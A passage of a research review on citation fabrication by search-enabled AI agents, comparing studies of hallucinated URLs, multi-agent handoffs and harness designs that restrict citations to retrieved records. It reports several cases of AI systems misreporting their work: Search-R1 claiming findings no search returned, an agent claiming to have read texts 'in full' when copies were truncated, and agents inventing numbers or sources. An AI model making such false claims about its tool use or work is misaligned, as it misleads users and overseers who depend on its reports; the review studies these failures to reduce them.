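Search-R1 is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search, with a reward only for answers that exactly matched the correct one. Answering "unknown" earned no reward, which may be why it almost never abstained. In 72% of its wrong answers after refusals, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. For example, after four refusals in a row, it wrote that it had "found out" who the father of Laertes was. This fabricated tool use fits the incentive account, although Search-R1 also differs from the Qwen3 models in its original weights and its prompt.

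Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory, and they responded more to the system prompt than to the tool. They abstained on 17.3% of the questions when the system prompt told them to answer "unknown" if they had no supporting evidence, compared with 3.2% when the tool returned a refusal. The three agents that obeyed refusals abstained on only 32.3% of the questions when given the same instruction.

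These refusals were unrealistically accurate, because Chandradevan and colleagues knew which questions had no answer in the index. With a simple detector based on the search engine's scores, Qwen3-8B abstained on about 26% of those questions. A stricter detector, which used a language model to judge each passage, raised this to 54–57%. But it also made the tool refuse at least once on about 30% of the questions that did have an answer.

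### What a test of citations would need

All of these experiments score values, answers or claims about the tool rather than references. After a failed search for a paper, a model may remember a real one and cite it correctly. In the test by Sethi and colleagues, a model couldn't remember a correct answer, because every account and patient was fictional. Their rates therefore don't measure how often models fabricate citations.

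Different failures may lead to different citation faults. An empty result gives the model nothing to copy, so any reference must come from memory and may be fabricated. Irrelevant results contain real papers, so a model that copies from them is more likely to cite one that doesn't support its claim. If a search succeeds but the page doesn't load properly, the agent may cite a real source and overstate how much of it they read. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report that received full marks from an automatic judge. In it, DeepSeek V4-Pro claimed to have coded two historical texts "in full", although the fetched copies were cut short.

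A direct test could use questions that each have a known relevant paper and remove that paper from the index. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research agent, reports tests that do this. Each run would continue from the same point after the search returns an error, an empty list, irrelevant papers or a damaged record. Some runs should instead receive the correct results, to show how often a remedy such as the status line makes the agent report a failure that did not happen. Others should have no search tool, to show whether a failed search leads to more fabrication than no search.

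The researchers would then record whether each reference exists, whether the tool returned it, and whether the agent claims to have found it by searching. They could not confirm that a source exists just by loading its web address, because some sites report success even for invented addresses. When Zhang requested random, non-existent pages from about 1,500 sites, 13.1% of the sites that answered returned code 200, which signals success. Academic papers would be easier to check than court cases, since Naboulsi found that legal references were far more often impossible to verify.

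A test that deliberately makes the tool fail might need fewer runs than a study of agents in normal use, because researchers don't have to wait for failures and fabrication may be more frequent. If 8% of answers after an empty result contained a fabricated citation, about 550 answers in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a remedy that halved the rate.

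## Why do agents with working search still cite pages that do not exist?

An agent whose searches succeed has real web addresses in its context and only needs to copy them, yet some of the addresses it cites are dead. Rao and colleagues measured how often this happened in ten search-enabled systems from 2025, using the 100 research questions in the DRBench benchmark. As before, a dead address counts as stale if the Wayback Machine has a copy and as hallucinated if it has none. The last column of the table is the number of addresses per answer multiplied by the share that were hallucinated.

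| System | Addresses per answer | Hallucinated | Stale | Hallucinated per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 6.4 | 3.0% | 4.8% | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17.4 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 0.6 |
| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 3.5% | 6.6% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 24.3 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16.1 | 4.8% | 1.1% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 3.4 | 5.4% | 0% | 0.2 |
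| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 3.0 | 7.4% | 0% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 4.0 | 8.7% | 0% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o with search | 3.9 | 8.8% | 0% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113.1 | 13.3% | 5.2% | 15.0 |

The study reports 53,090 addresses in total, but these ten systems cited only 23,269, so the total probably includes systems that Rao and colleagues left out of the analysis. Three of the excluded systems had a hallucination rate of 100%, which Rao and colleagues took as a sign that those systems had retrieved nothing from the web.

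### One model in two products

Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in the table twice, once with ordinary search and once in Google's deep research agent. The deep research version cited seven times as many addresses, and the share that were hallucinated rose from 4.8% to 13.3%. As a result, the number of hallucinated addresses per answer rose from about 0.8 to about 15. If the rate had stayed at 4.8%, the additional citations alone would have raised the number to about 5.4.

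Because the model has the same name in both products, this comparison suggests that the architecture caused the difference. But Google may have trained the deep research version further, and nobody outside the company can check.

OpenAI's products show the opposite pattern. Its deep research agent had a lower rate (3.5%) than any of its four models with ordinary search (5.4% to 8.8%), but the agent probably runs on a different model from all four.

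Rao and colleagues report that 10.7% of the web addresses from two deep research agents, taken together, were hallucinated, against 4.8% for the eight systems with ordinary search. They calculate that a gap this large would almost never arise by chance. But their test treats each address as independent evidence, even though the deep research addresses come from only two agents. Gemini's agent supplied 73% of those addresses and about 91% of the hallucinated ones. The other agent's rate was 3.5%, below the average for ordinary search. The study therefore shows a higher rate for Gemini's agent, but not for deep research agents in general.

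Deep research agents can also cite more faithfully than the models they are built on. In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's deep research agent with o3, the model that powered it in July 2025. They gave o3 a search tool and a page reader, with at most five tool calls. The deep research agent's cited statements matched their source 78.9% of the time, and o3's did 31.4% of the time. The figures were 72.9% for Gemini's deep research agent and 59.2% for the plain Gemini model. They suspect that both products have an extra writing stage or further training, so the gains may not come from the architecture alone. Their measure also counts invented links and real pages that don't support the statement as the same kind of error, so Gemini's deep research agent could score higher than the plain model and still invent more links.

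### Does a missing page mean an invented one?

Missing archive copies inflate the hallucination rate, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Yet they also give gaps in the archive as one reason for calling their rates lower bounds.

Their other main reason is that they excluded pages that blocked their checking program. But when they opened a sample of these pages in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites, so excluding them hid very few fakes.

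The same browser test suggests that some of the addresses counted as failures were real. About half of those that had returned a connection error led to working sites, as did 99% of those that had returned "too many requests". The main analysis treated both responses as failures to load, so if the archive had no copy of such a page, its address would have counted as hallucinated even though the page was still online.

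Other errors lower the published rate. Zhang's test of random addresses showed that some sites report success for any address, even an invented one. Because there are errors in both directions, the true rate could be above or below the published one.

Rao and colleagues' second dataset, ExpertQA, suggests how often real addresses fail to load. According to their appendix, they took the addresses for its 2,177 expert questions from the fields where each company's interface lists its search results, so the model probably didn't write most of them. Even so, 4.2% failed to load for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the archive had no copy of half of the pages that failed, the test would class 2–5% of genuine search results as hallucinated, which is close to the rates for the best systems in the table.

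This also changes how to interpret the comparison between academic fields. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.4% of addresses in medicine failed to load, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. If the addresses came from the search tool, the difference is more likely due to medical websites moving or blocking pages than to the model inventing addresses.

Failed downloads are even weaker evidence of fabrication when the checking program obeys sites' restrictions on automated visitors. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) used such a program on 396,670 distinct web addresses from ten models with search and could retrieve only 58.3% of them. The failures do not show that the models invented the rest.

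Vanished pages probably can't explain the rate of hallucinated addresses for Gemini's deep research agent. OpenAI's agent had 3.5 hallucinated addresses for every 6.6 stale ones. If all of those hallucinated addresses were really dead pages that the archive had missed, the same ratio applied to Gemini's 5.2% of stale addresses would give another 2.8% that were real but never archived. That would leave more than 10% of Gemini's addresses unexplained. The estimate assumes that the archive covers both agents' sources equally well, and Gemini's agent, which cites 113 addresses per answer, may reach more obscure pages. But to account for most of the gap, the archive's coverage of Gemini's sources would have to be far worse than its coverage of OpenAI's.

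### What stale links suggest about retrieval

A stale link once worked, and a model that makes up an address is unlikely to produce one that used to work. Rao and colleagues therefore read stale links as evidence that the agent retrieved them from a partly outdated search index. Stale links made up about 65% of the failed addresses from OpenAI's deep research agent and about 60% of those from the Claude models.

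The four OpenAI models with ordinary search had no stale links. All of their roughly 109 failed addresses were missing from the archive. Rao and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with a model that writes addresses without basing them on its search results, but that they cannot confirm it.

Other explanations also fit. A frequently updated search index would return few dead pages, so most of the remaining failures would be invented addresses, even if the model had copied all its other addresses correctly. A measurement fault might also explain the count of exactly zero out of 109, since the archive might not have recognised these models' addresses if they carried extra text, such as a tracking tag.

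These models probably retrieved most of what they cited, because more than 90% of their addresses worked. Rao and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues' (2025) study of medical answers, in which models without web access gave valid addresses only 40–70% of the time.

Stale links don't prove retrieval either, because a model may have memorised a real address in training and repeated it after the page disappeared. To distinguish this from an outdated search index, a researcher would need to know which addresses the search returned. Amani and colleagues had that information for their donated conversations, but Rao and colleagues had only the finished answers.

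### How a real search can lead to a false address

There are at least five ways in which an agent with working search could end up with an address or reference that doesn't exist. A log of the run could help to distinguish them:

| What went wrong | What the log would show |
|---|---|
| The model miscopied an address | A search result that differs by a few characters |
| It wrote an address from memory | No similar address in the results |
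| It combined two addresses | The site in one result and the rest of the address in another |
| The source got lost between agents | The right address in an early agent's results but not in the final writer's input |
| It copied a fake from a page | The same fake in the text of a page the agent read |

A model that writes its citations as free text can miscopy an address because it has to generate the address again, one fragment at a time. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that training minimises the average error per fragment, which doesn't guarantee that a long output will be exactly right. As a hypothetical example, if an address had 30 fragments and the model copied each one correctly 99.9% of the time, about 3% of its addresses would contain an error. The paper tested much longer strings than web addresses, but copying errors could still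 matter because a single wrong digit can turn a real address into one that never existed.

An agent that rewrites its report several times has more chances to make such errors. TrajectoryKit, one of the systems described below, replaces its whole draft with each revision, so the model has to write every reference again.

The model may also write an address from memory even after searching. *ReportBench* gives an example from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a search tool and a page reader. The model described a system that counts bus passengers from camera images and linked to a paper about it on ResearchGate. The link followed the site's usual format, with a nine-digit number followed by the title, but Li and colleagues found that the page did not exist. They don't report what the search had returned, so the model may have made up the number or copied it incorrectly from a real result.

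There is also evidence that agents mix what they remember with what they retrieve. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe a report that cited a real Japanese study of food safety but included details absent from the notes the model was working from. Some of those details do appear in the study, so the model had probably seen it in training. A model that adds facts from memory could also add web addresses from memory.

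Rao and colleagues suggest that agents may combine patterns from several retrieved pages. If one result is an article in the *Journal of Shift Medicine* and another is the Lindqvist and Moreau paper on a hospital's website, the model might join the journal's address format to the paper's title and cite a page that exists on neither site. More retrieved pages would give it more patterns to combine, which could help explain the high rate for Gemini's deep research agent. Rao and colleagues had no logs to test this hypothesis.

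Copying fake references from published papers probably adds little to the rates in the first table. Rao and colleagues cite an audit by Sakai and colleagues (2026), which found hallucinated references in 0.28% of papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and in 2.59% in 2025. These percentages count papers with at least one fake, so the percentage of references that are fake would be much smaller. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of references in arXiv papers from August 2025 did not exist. At that rate, an agent that copied 40 references would pick up about 0.16 fakes on average. Copying matters more for agents that take references from other papers' bibliographies than for those that cite the pages they have read.

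### When one agent writes for another

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents, so the one that writes the report may never see the original pages. Hirsch and colleagues studied three such open-source systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which writes the first draft.

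The study tested each agent separately on 20 questions from DRBench. A language model compared sampled sentences from the agent's output with the material the agent had received. A sentence counted as a mistake if that material didn't support it, if it relied on material without a source, or if the agent had dropped any citation the sentence needed. Errors already in the material didn't count against the agent.

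In each system, at least two roles used the same model, so the differences between those roles can't come from the weights:

| Model and system | Role | Sentences tested | Sentences with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b in TrajectoryKit | Searcher | 154 | 14.9% |
| | Researcher | 200 | 50.0% |
| | Orchestrator | 176 | 92.5% |
| GPT-5 mini in MS-Agent | Researcher | 170 | 46.6% |
| | Reporter | 190 | 61.6% |
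| GPT-5.2 in AI-Q | Planner | 121 | 22.0% |
| | Orchestrator | 193 | 30.9% |

In all three systems, the role closer to the final report made more mistakes. The difference is largest in TrajectoryKit, where the same model made a mistake in about one sentence in seven when summarising a single page and in more than nine out of ten when writing the report. The AI-Q comparison is less fair than the others, because AI-Q's planner isn't supposed to cite sources and the test did not count missing citations against it.

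The architecture determines each agent's task and what it has to work with. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator never searches. It receives summaries of individual pages and the researcher agents' answers, which have no numbered markers linking sentences to sources. But writing a long report is also harder than summarising one page, and a single agent would still have to write the report. To find out whether dividing the work causes mistakes, researchers would have to compare TrajectoryKit with a single agent that used the same model and tools.

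The model matters too. The orchestrator made a mistake in 16.8% of sentences in MS-Agent, where it runs on GPT-5, and in 92.5% in TrajectoryKit. Hirsch and colleagues conclude that the type of error depends more on the model's capability than on the architecture, which the three systems largely share. The searchers' summaries contained mistakes in 14.9% of sentences with gpt-oss-20b and in 0.9% with GPT-5 nano in MS-Agent. Hirsch and colleagues describe the two summarising steps as otherwise identical, but according to their appendix, the steps use different prompts and page-length limits, and MS-Agent passes short pages through without summarising them. Some of the gap between the searchers may therefore come from the architecture.

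In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors traced from the final reports were unsupported statements, often a precise statistic attached to a real source that doesn't contain it. Before tracing these errors, Hirsch and colleagues removed any web address missing from the log of retrieved pages, so the study does not show how often the agent invented addresses.

Hirsch and colleagues show how a source can get lost on the way to the report. MS-Agent stores what it finds in notes, each with a short code and a list of web addresses. Later agents cite the code, and the orchestrator is supposed to replace it with the addresses. Sometimes it doesn't, and the report cites a code that means nothing to the reader. In AI-Q, a researcher agent's note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders with its web address, but the orchestrator reworded the sentence and dropped the citation. If the final writer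 had to give an address for every claim, it might invent one. Both the handover and the model's response to it would then have caused the fabricated citation, though Hirsch and colleagues did not test this.

The study traces 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, but its method makes a high figure more likely. It checks the orchestrator first and looks at earlier agents only if the orchestrator handled the sentence correctly, so when two agents both made a mistake, the error is assigned to the later one. The judge agreed with human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences, all from AI-Q.

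AI-Q's citations improved slightly when Hirsch and colleagues changed the handover but kept the same model. Replacing the researchers' notes with excerpts from the original pages raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to 69.7%. An instruction not to use information without a citation raised it to 69.6%. The test used 50 questions and each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so either gain could be partly due to chance.

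### Does more searching make it worse?

Rao and colleagues suggest that errors may build up as an agent does more rounds of search. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by varying the amount of searching while keeping the model the same.

They first tested 14 models as deep research agents on 130 questions. A link passed if the page returned content, so paywalls and blocked pages counted as failures along with invented addresses. For twelve of the models, more than 94% of links worked, and GPT-5.4 had one failure in 2,159 checks. The other two, the open-weights models gpt-oss-120b (83.9%) and Llama 4 Maverick (80.8%), produced a cited report for only 40% and 30% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the weakest commercial model on this measure, with 5.9% of its links failing, compared with 18.5% for the 2025 Gemini deep research agent in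 Rao and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models, agents and checking methods, so newer weights may not explain the difference.

Onweller and colleagues then changed the maximum number of tool calls for two models. Another language model judged whether each cited page supported the facts attributed to it.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: links that worked | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: links that worked | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
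|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 78.6% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 98.5% | 43.0% | 100% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 98.6% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 100% | 35.5% | 100% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 37.2% | 100% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100% | 57.9% |

As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of working links showed no clear trend. In these agents, more searching seems to have led to more unsupported citations but not to more invented links.

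Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to information overload. As sources accumulate, the model may find it harder to track which claim came from which source. This explanation is plausible, but the scoring may exaggerate the effect. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, their program applies it to every earlier uncited sentence in the passage. If agents write longer passages after more searching, a citation could fail because of sentences it was never meant to support.

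The size of the fall also depends heavily on the results at the lowest and highest numbers of calls. Between 10 and 100 calls, accuracy fell by only 9 points for GPT-5.4 and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's result at 150 calls looks particularly doubtful, because it scored 47.7% in the main benchmark, where the leading models made between 73 and 211 calls. Some of the percentages may be based on very few citations (78.6%, for example, is 11 out of 14).

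Small samples could also hide a slight rise in invented addresses. In a sample of 50 citations, one dead link changes the rate by 2 percentage points, so an increase from 1% to 3% would be easy to miss. A rate of 13.3%, like that of Gemini's deep research agent, would probably have shown up, since it would mean six or seven dead links in every 50. That agent's problem therefore seems to have a cause other than the number of searches alone, such as how it turns retrieved pages into citations.

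## Can the permitted actions rule fabrication out?

An agent that has just read a real page can still cite an invented address if the harness lets the model write any text where a reference belongs. The action space is the set of things the harness lets the model do or write at each step. If it includes no way to write a new reference, the model cannot invent one, however it was trained.

### Typing, checking and selecting

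Suppose again that Lindqvist and Moreau's paper on reaction times is real and that an agent's search has found it. In the free design, the model types the reference itself. In a checked design, the model also types the reference, but a program looks it up before the user sees it. If the reference fails this check, the program can delete it or report the failure to the model and leave the next step to the model.

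A selection design works like the restricted design described earlier. The harness gives each retrieved record a short identifier, such as R1, and the model can only attach one of these identifiers to a claim. Software then prints the stored record:

```
retrieved = {}          # records found in this run

when the model calls search(query):
    for each record in store.search(query):
        retrieved[record.id] = record
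    show the records and their ids to the model

when the model calls cite(claim, id):
    if id is in retrieved:
        print claim, then retrieved[id].reference
    else:
        return "unknown id" to the model
```

A reference reaches the user only if its identifier is in `retrieved`. Only the search function adds records to `retrieved`, and it copies them from the store. So every printed reference is a copy of a record in the store, and if every record there describes a source that exists, every printed reference does too. This holds for any model weights and any prompt. The designer only has to test that the code is correct.

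The guarantee fails if the store contains fakes, as Google Scholar does. On the open web, the store would be the set of pages the harness has loaded. If the model can request any address, and a site reports success for every request, an invented address could still get into `retrieved`. The code also leaves the claim as free text, so the model could write "Lindqvist and Moreau (2021) found the same" in it. A designer would have to search the text for such mentions.

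Selection also has drawbacks. The model can't cite a real paper unless the search finds it, even if it could have produced the correct citation from its training. And if a user demands ten sources when the search returned six relevant ones, the model can't invent the other four, but it may pad the list with irrelevant papers.

Rao and colleagues point out that WebGPT, an early browsing system, took its references only from pages it had visited. They suggest the same restriction for current products but did not test it.

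Permitted actions can rule fabrication out only if the code enforces them. The system prompt of *CiteGuard* (2025), an agent that finds the paper a passage should cite, lists the permitted actions and tells the model it can select papers only after a search. Unless the harness also rejects other selections, an instruction like this works only when the model follows it.

### A real source can still be the wrong one

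The guarantee that every cited source is real does not ensure that the source supports the claim. A program that picked identifiers at random would also cite only real sources. The code above would let the model cite Lindqvist and Moreau for a claim about dosing errors, even if the paper did not support it.

Citing a real paper that does not support the claim can be far more common than fabrication. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave agents ten biomedical search tools and unsolved research questions. Of 4,863 citations, only 0.7% had an identifier that led nowhere. Among the rest, a language model judged that 15.9% pointed to a paper that did not support the claim, while a model from another family judged that 10.6% did. In one case, an agent reported that mRNA vaccines remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and gave the PubMed number of an eye study that does not mention vaccines.

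Some of these wrong papers may have been cited because the agent invented an identifier. PubMed numbers its records roughly in sequence, so a made-up number usually belongs to some other real article. In the vaccine example, the agent named the right trial in its text and got only the number wrong. This citation would pass a check that the number exists, but probably not the selection rule, which requires the identifier to belong to a record from the agent's own searches.

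Searching can also make citations less likely to contradict the claim. *MagTrace* (2026) tested language models on reports of magnetic order in scientific papers. When the models worked from memory, 17% of the cited abstracts that a judge could read contradicted the claim, compared with 5% after a single search and 7% with a full agent. All of these papers were real, so they would have passed a check for existence.

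A designer can go further and require an exact quotation from the source. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) does this with constrained decoding. At each step as the model writes, a program blocks every fragment of text that could not continue a valid citation. After a claim, the model can write only the identifier of a supplied document, followed by words from that document.

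They scored the citations from 0 to 100 by how well they matched the documents and passages that annotators had marked as evidence (for two of the three datasets, a language model marked the passages). These are the results for Qwen3-8B on two of the datasets:

| Questions | What the score covers | Instructions only | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (ASQA) | Right documents | 33.9 | 74.6 |
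| | Right passages | 12.8 | 55.1 |
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | Right documents | 58.1 | 43.4 |
| | Right passages | 6.2 | 17.4 |

The constraint guaranteed that every quotation was genuine, but on the biomedical questions most quotations did not match the marked evidence. The order of the documents seems to have influenced which ones the model cited, as 81.8% of the biomedical citations went to the first two of the five supplied. The format could also leave the user without an answer, because the harness discarded the output if the model still could not complete a valid citation after three restarts.

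Checking whether a source supports a claim requires a judgement about meaning, so it can't offer the same kind of guarantee. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) set an automatic checker to catch 90% of mismatches in easy examples, which paired claims with the wrong passages. At the same setting, the checker caught only 37% of harder examples that people had labelled as unsupported.

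Even a list of real and relevant papers can be a poor selection. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), eleven models each chose up to ten papers from random sets of thirty and tended to choose the same ones. Eight human experts given the same task showed no comparable shared preference.

### Who writes the record?

Even after an agent finds the right paper, the model can still get the authors, title, year or page numbers wrong if it writes them itself. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* found that models without retrieval named a real indexed paper in more than 40% of responses but often failed to attribute it to the right authors. It recommends that retrieval supply the full record instead of leaving the model to complete it.

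*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) describes a system that does this for DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The model searches DBLP, chooses a paper, and passes the paper's DBLP key to the server, which fetches the entry and adds it to a collection. When the model has finished, the server writes the collection to a file and returns only the file's location to the model. The model writes none of the bibliographic details in the file.

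Szeider tested the system on 104 vague descriptions of papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and repeated the test three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used either ordinary web search or DBLP search. With DBLP search, either the model or the server wrote the entries.

| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes the entry | DBLP, server writes the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect entry | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
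| Right paper, details or authors missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong values in the entry | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The two DBLP designs found the right paper about equally often (83.6% and 82.7%). Letting the server write the entry improved only completeness, and the test guaranteed that improvement because the answer key also came from DBLP. When the model wrote the entries from DBLP data, it left out details such as page numbers but did not corrupt any. With web search, the model sometimes changed an unfamiliar name into a more common one or invented page numbers. However, the comparison with web search is biased towards DBLP because every paper in the test was in that database.

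The wrong-paper rate hardly changed across the three designs. Szeider attributes these errors to ambiguous descriptions. "Chaki ieee25" fits several papers, for example, and the agent could not ask which one the user meant.

Szeider's server is slightly more permissive than the selection rule. The model still types the DBLP key, and the server accepts any valid key, even one that no search returned. The model adds each paper to the collection immediately after finding it, which reduces the risk of miscopying the key.

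Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, studied a compromise in which the model still writes the final entry but has an authoritative record to work from. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for each reference in BibTeX, a format with separate fields for author, year and so on. With web search alone, the models got 83.6% of fields right, but only 50.9% of entries had every field right. Field accuracy was 92.7% for highly cited papers and 65.0% for recent ones, even though the models searched for nearly all of the recent ones.

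They then added clibib, a tool that retrieves publishers' records through the reference manager Zotero. In the one-stage design, the model searched the web, called clibib and wrote the entry in a single loop. In the two-stage design, the model first wrote an entry using web search alone. A program then called clibib, and the model revised its entry against the record without access to any tools. The table gives the share of correct fields and the share of originally correct fields that each design made wrong. Google's interface did not allow Gemini to use both tools at once, so it has no one-stage result.

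| Model | Correct: web search only | Correct: one stage | Correct: two stages | Made wrong: one stage | Made wrong: two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | – | 94.9% | – | 1.0% |

Across the three models, fully correct entries rose from 50.9% with web search alone to 78.3% with the two-stage design. Only 0.8% of correct fields became wrong with two stages, compared with 4.8% with one. But most of the rise in fully correct entries came from access to the records, since the one-stage design had already reached 69.2% for GPT-5 and 70.4% for Claude.

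Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the two-stage design's better results to separating search from revision, and suggest that a model does better when it only has to compare two entries. But the two-stage program also looked up each paper by the web address, DOI or title already in the researchers' dataset, while the one-stage model had to find the paper itself. GPT-5's results suggest that this mattered a great deal. Its largest gain was in fields copied from a different paper, where the share corrected rose from 15% to 57%. An agent in normal use would not have the right address in advance, so for a fair comparison the program would have to use the identifier that the model found.

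The answer key also favours both designs that use clibib, because Rao and Callison-Burch built much of the key with it. A mistake in clibib's records could therefore count as a correct answer. All 931 papers exist, so the study measures metadata errors and does not show how often any of the designs would prevent a fabricated citation.

### The same rule applied to numbers

*PEN-STACK* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) applied a similar rule to quantities. It is a set of 22 tools for planning how to insert genes into a human genome. Each tool returns either a record with a value and its origin, or an explicit "unknown" if the question is outside the tool's scope.

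Three models received 40 planning goals. Each goal required six quantities that only a tool could calculate, such as the predicted number of unintended insertion sites. A quantity counted as fabricated if the model stated it as fact and no tool call had produced it. When the models had tools, a separate audit compared every number they gave with the result of a direct call to the tool.

| Model | Fabricated, no tools | Fabricated, no tools but told not to invent | Goals that passed the audit, with tools | Quantities resolved, with tools |
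|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 0% | 40 of 40 | 81% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (120B) | 100% | 0% | 40 of 40 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 97.1% | 2.1% | 40 of 40 | 27% |

The small Qwen model invented nothing with the tools, but it also completed little. The tools, as the researchers set them up, could supply numbers for only four of the six quantities. Qwen obtained all four on one of the 40 goals, while Haiku did so on 30 and Nemotron on 34. Quantities counted as "resolved" include those for which a tool returned "unknown".

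The design guarantees only part of the result. A number can't normally get into a tool's record unless the tool produced it. But each model answered two or three of the goals in ordinary text without calling a tool, and the design could not stop it from inventing a number there. The audit found no invented numbers in those answers, but that finding covers only these runs. Zero failures in 40 goals is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

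Even the records are not fully protected, because code running in the same program can build a false record or alter a real one, and the protection ends when a record leaves the program as plain data. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues therefore advise against running the library in the same environment as an agent that can execute its own code, unless the two are isolated. The same advice would apply to a citation system, since a model that could edit `retrieved` could add a fake entry to it.

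The prompt told the models to fill in all six fields, which makes the rates of 97% to 100% without tools less alarming. An explicit instruction not to invent numbers nearly eliminated fabrication, much as the status line did for Sethi and colleagues. With that instruction, Qwen gave an invented number on five of the 40 goals, compared with none when it had tools, and the difference could still be due to chance. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues argue that a prompt provides no guarantee, because even for the models with no failures, the true rate could be as high as 1.58% of quantities. They are right, but the experiment doesn't show that tools prevented more fabrication than a well-written prompt. The case for the tools depends on the design of the records and on the fact that a prompt can't supply the missing numbers.

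A number from a tool can also be wrong, just as a real source can fail to support a claim. One of the six quantities comes from a model that predicts how strongly an inserted gene will be expressed. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with measurements when it used detailed data, but only about 0.16 when it used the coarser data it receives by default. Predictions from either kind of data would pass the audit, although the tool marks those from the coarser data as unvalidated.

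PEN-STACK's results concern quantities, so the rates do not apply to references. The developers also wrote the goals and the scoring rule, and they tested no leading model. The logic of PEN-STACK's rule still applies to references, because a reference list that software builds from stored records is protected in the same way as a number in one of PEN-STACK's records.

### Letting the model check its own links

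Rao and colleagues tested the checked design with urlhealth, a tool that requests a web address and reports it as live, dead but archived, probably hallucinated, or unknown. They gave the tool to three models with web search and asked 435 questions from ExpertQA. The models could check their citations and replace any that failed. The table shows the share of addresses that were broken, whether stale or invented, and the share that the tool could not classify.

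| Model | Broken, without the tool | Broken, with the tool | Unknown, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

Rao and colleagues calculate that broken links became 6 to 79 times rarer, depending on the model, and fell below 1% in all three. In a second breakdown, of all the addresses each model proposed, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's are classed as probably hallucinated. This rate is three times the final rate in the table, perhaps because the breakdown includes addresses that the model later dropped.

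The unknown addresses make the remaining rate uncertain. The tool counts an address as broken only if the site answers "not found" (code 404), and counts any other failure as unknown. In Rao and colleagues' browser test, described earlier, 8.5% to 13.5% of the unknown addresses were dead, depending on the model. If the same proportions applied here, another 1.4% to 2.2% of addresses would be dead, which is more than the tool's own figures for broken links.

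The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the two conditions may count different kinds of address. The original ExpertQA addresses came from lists of search results and averaged 46.4 per question for GPT-5.1. With the tool, the model proposed an average of 11.1. If the rates without the tool are based on those longer lists, some of the improvement could come from citing fewer and better-chosen pages. A fairer comparison would count only the addresses in the finished answers, with and without the tool.

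The checker's success depended on whether the model acted on its reports. In a preliminary experiment with gpt-5-nano, a smaller model, 7.5% of the addresses in the final answers were not live. The model called the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had flagged, and 48 hallucinated addresses remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. Replacing gpt-5-nano with GPT-5.1 in the same setup cut the rate to 0.6%.

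A designer could fix this without changing the model by having the harness delete every flagged address before the user sees the answer. That would have removed all 48. It would also delete the addresses of some real pages that the tool had wrongly flagged, and leave some claims without a source. The harness would still need a rule for the unknown addresses, most of which were on working sites.

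## Does the same architecture help every model equally?

The link checker nearly eliminated broken links from GPT-5.1's answers but left many in gpt-5-nano's, so the benefit of a design can depend on the model. Researchers have to run several models under several conditions to find out how often this happens.

### Four models and five prompts

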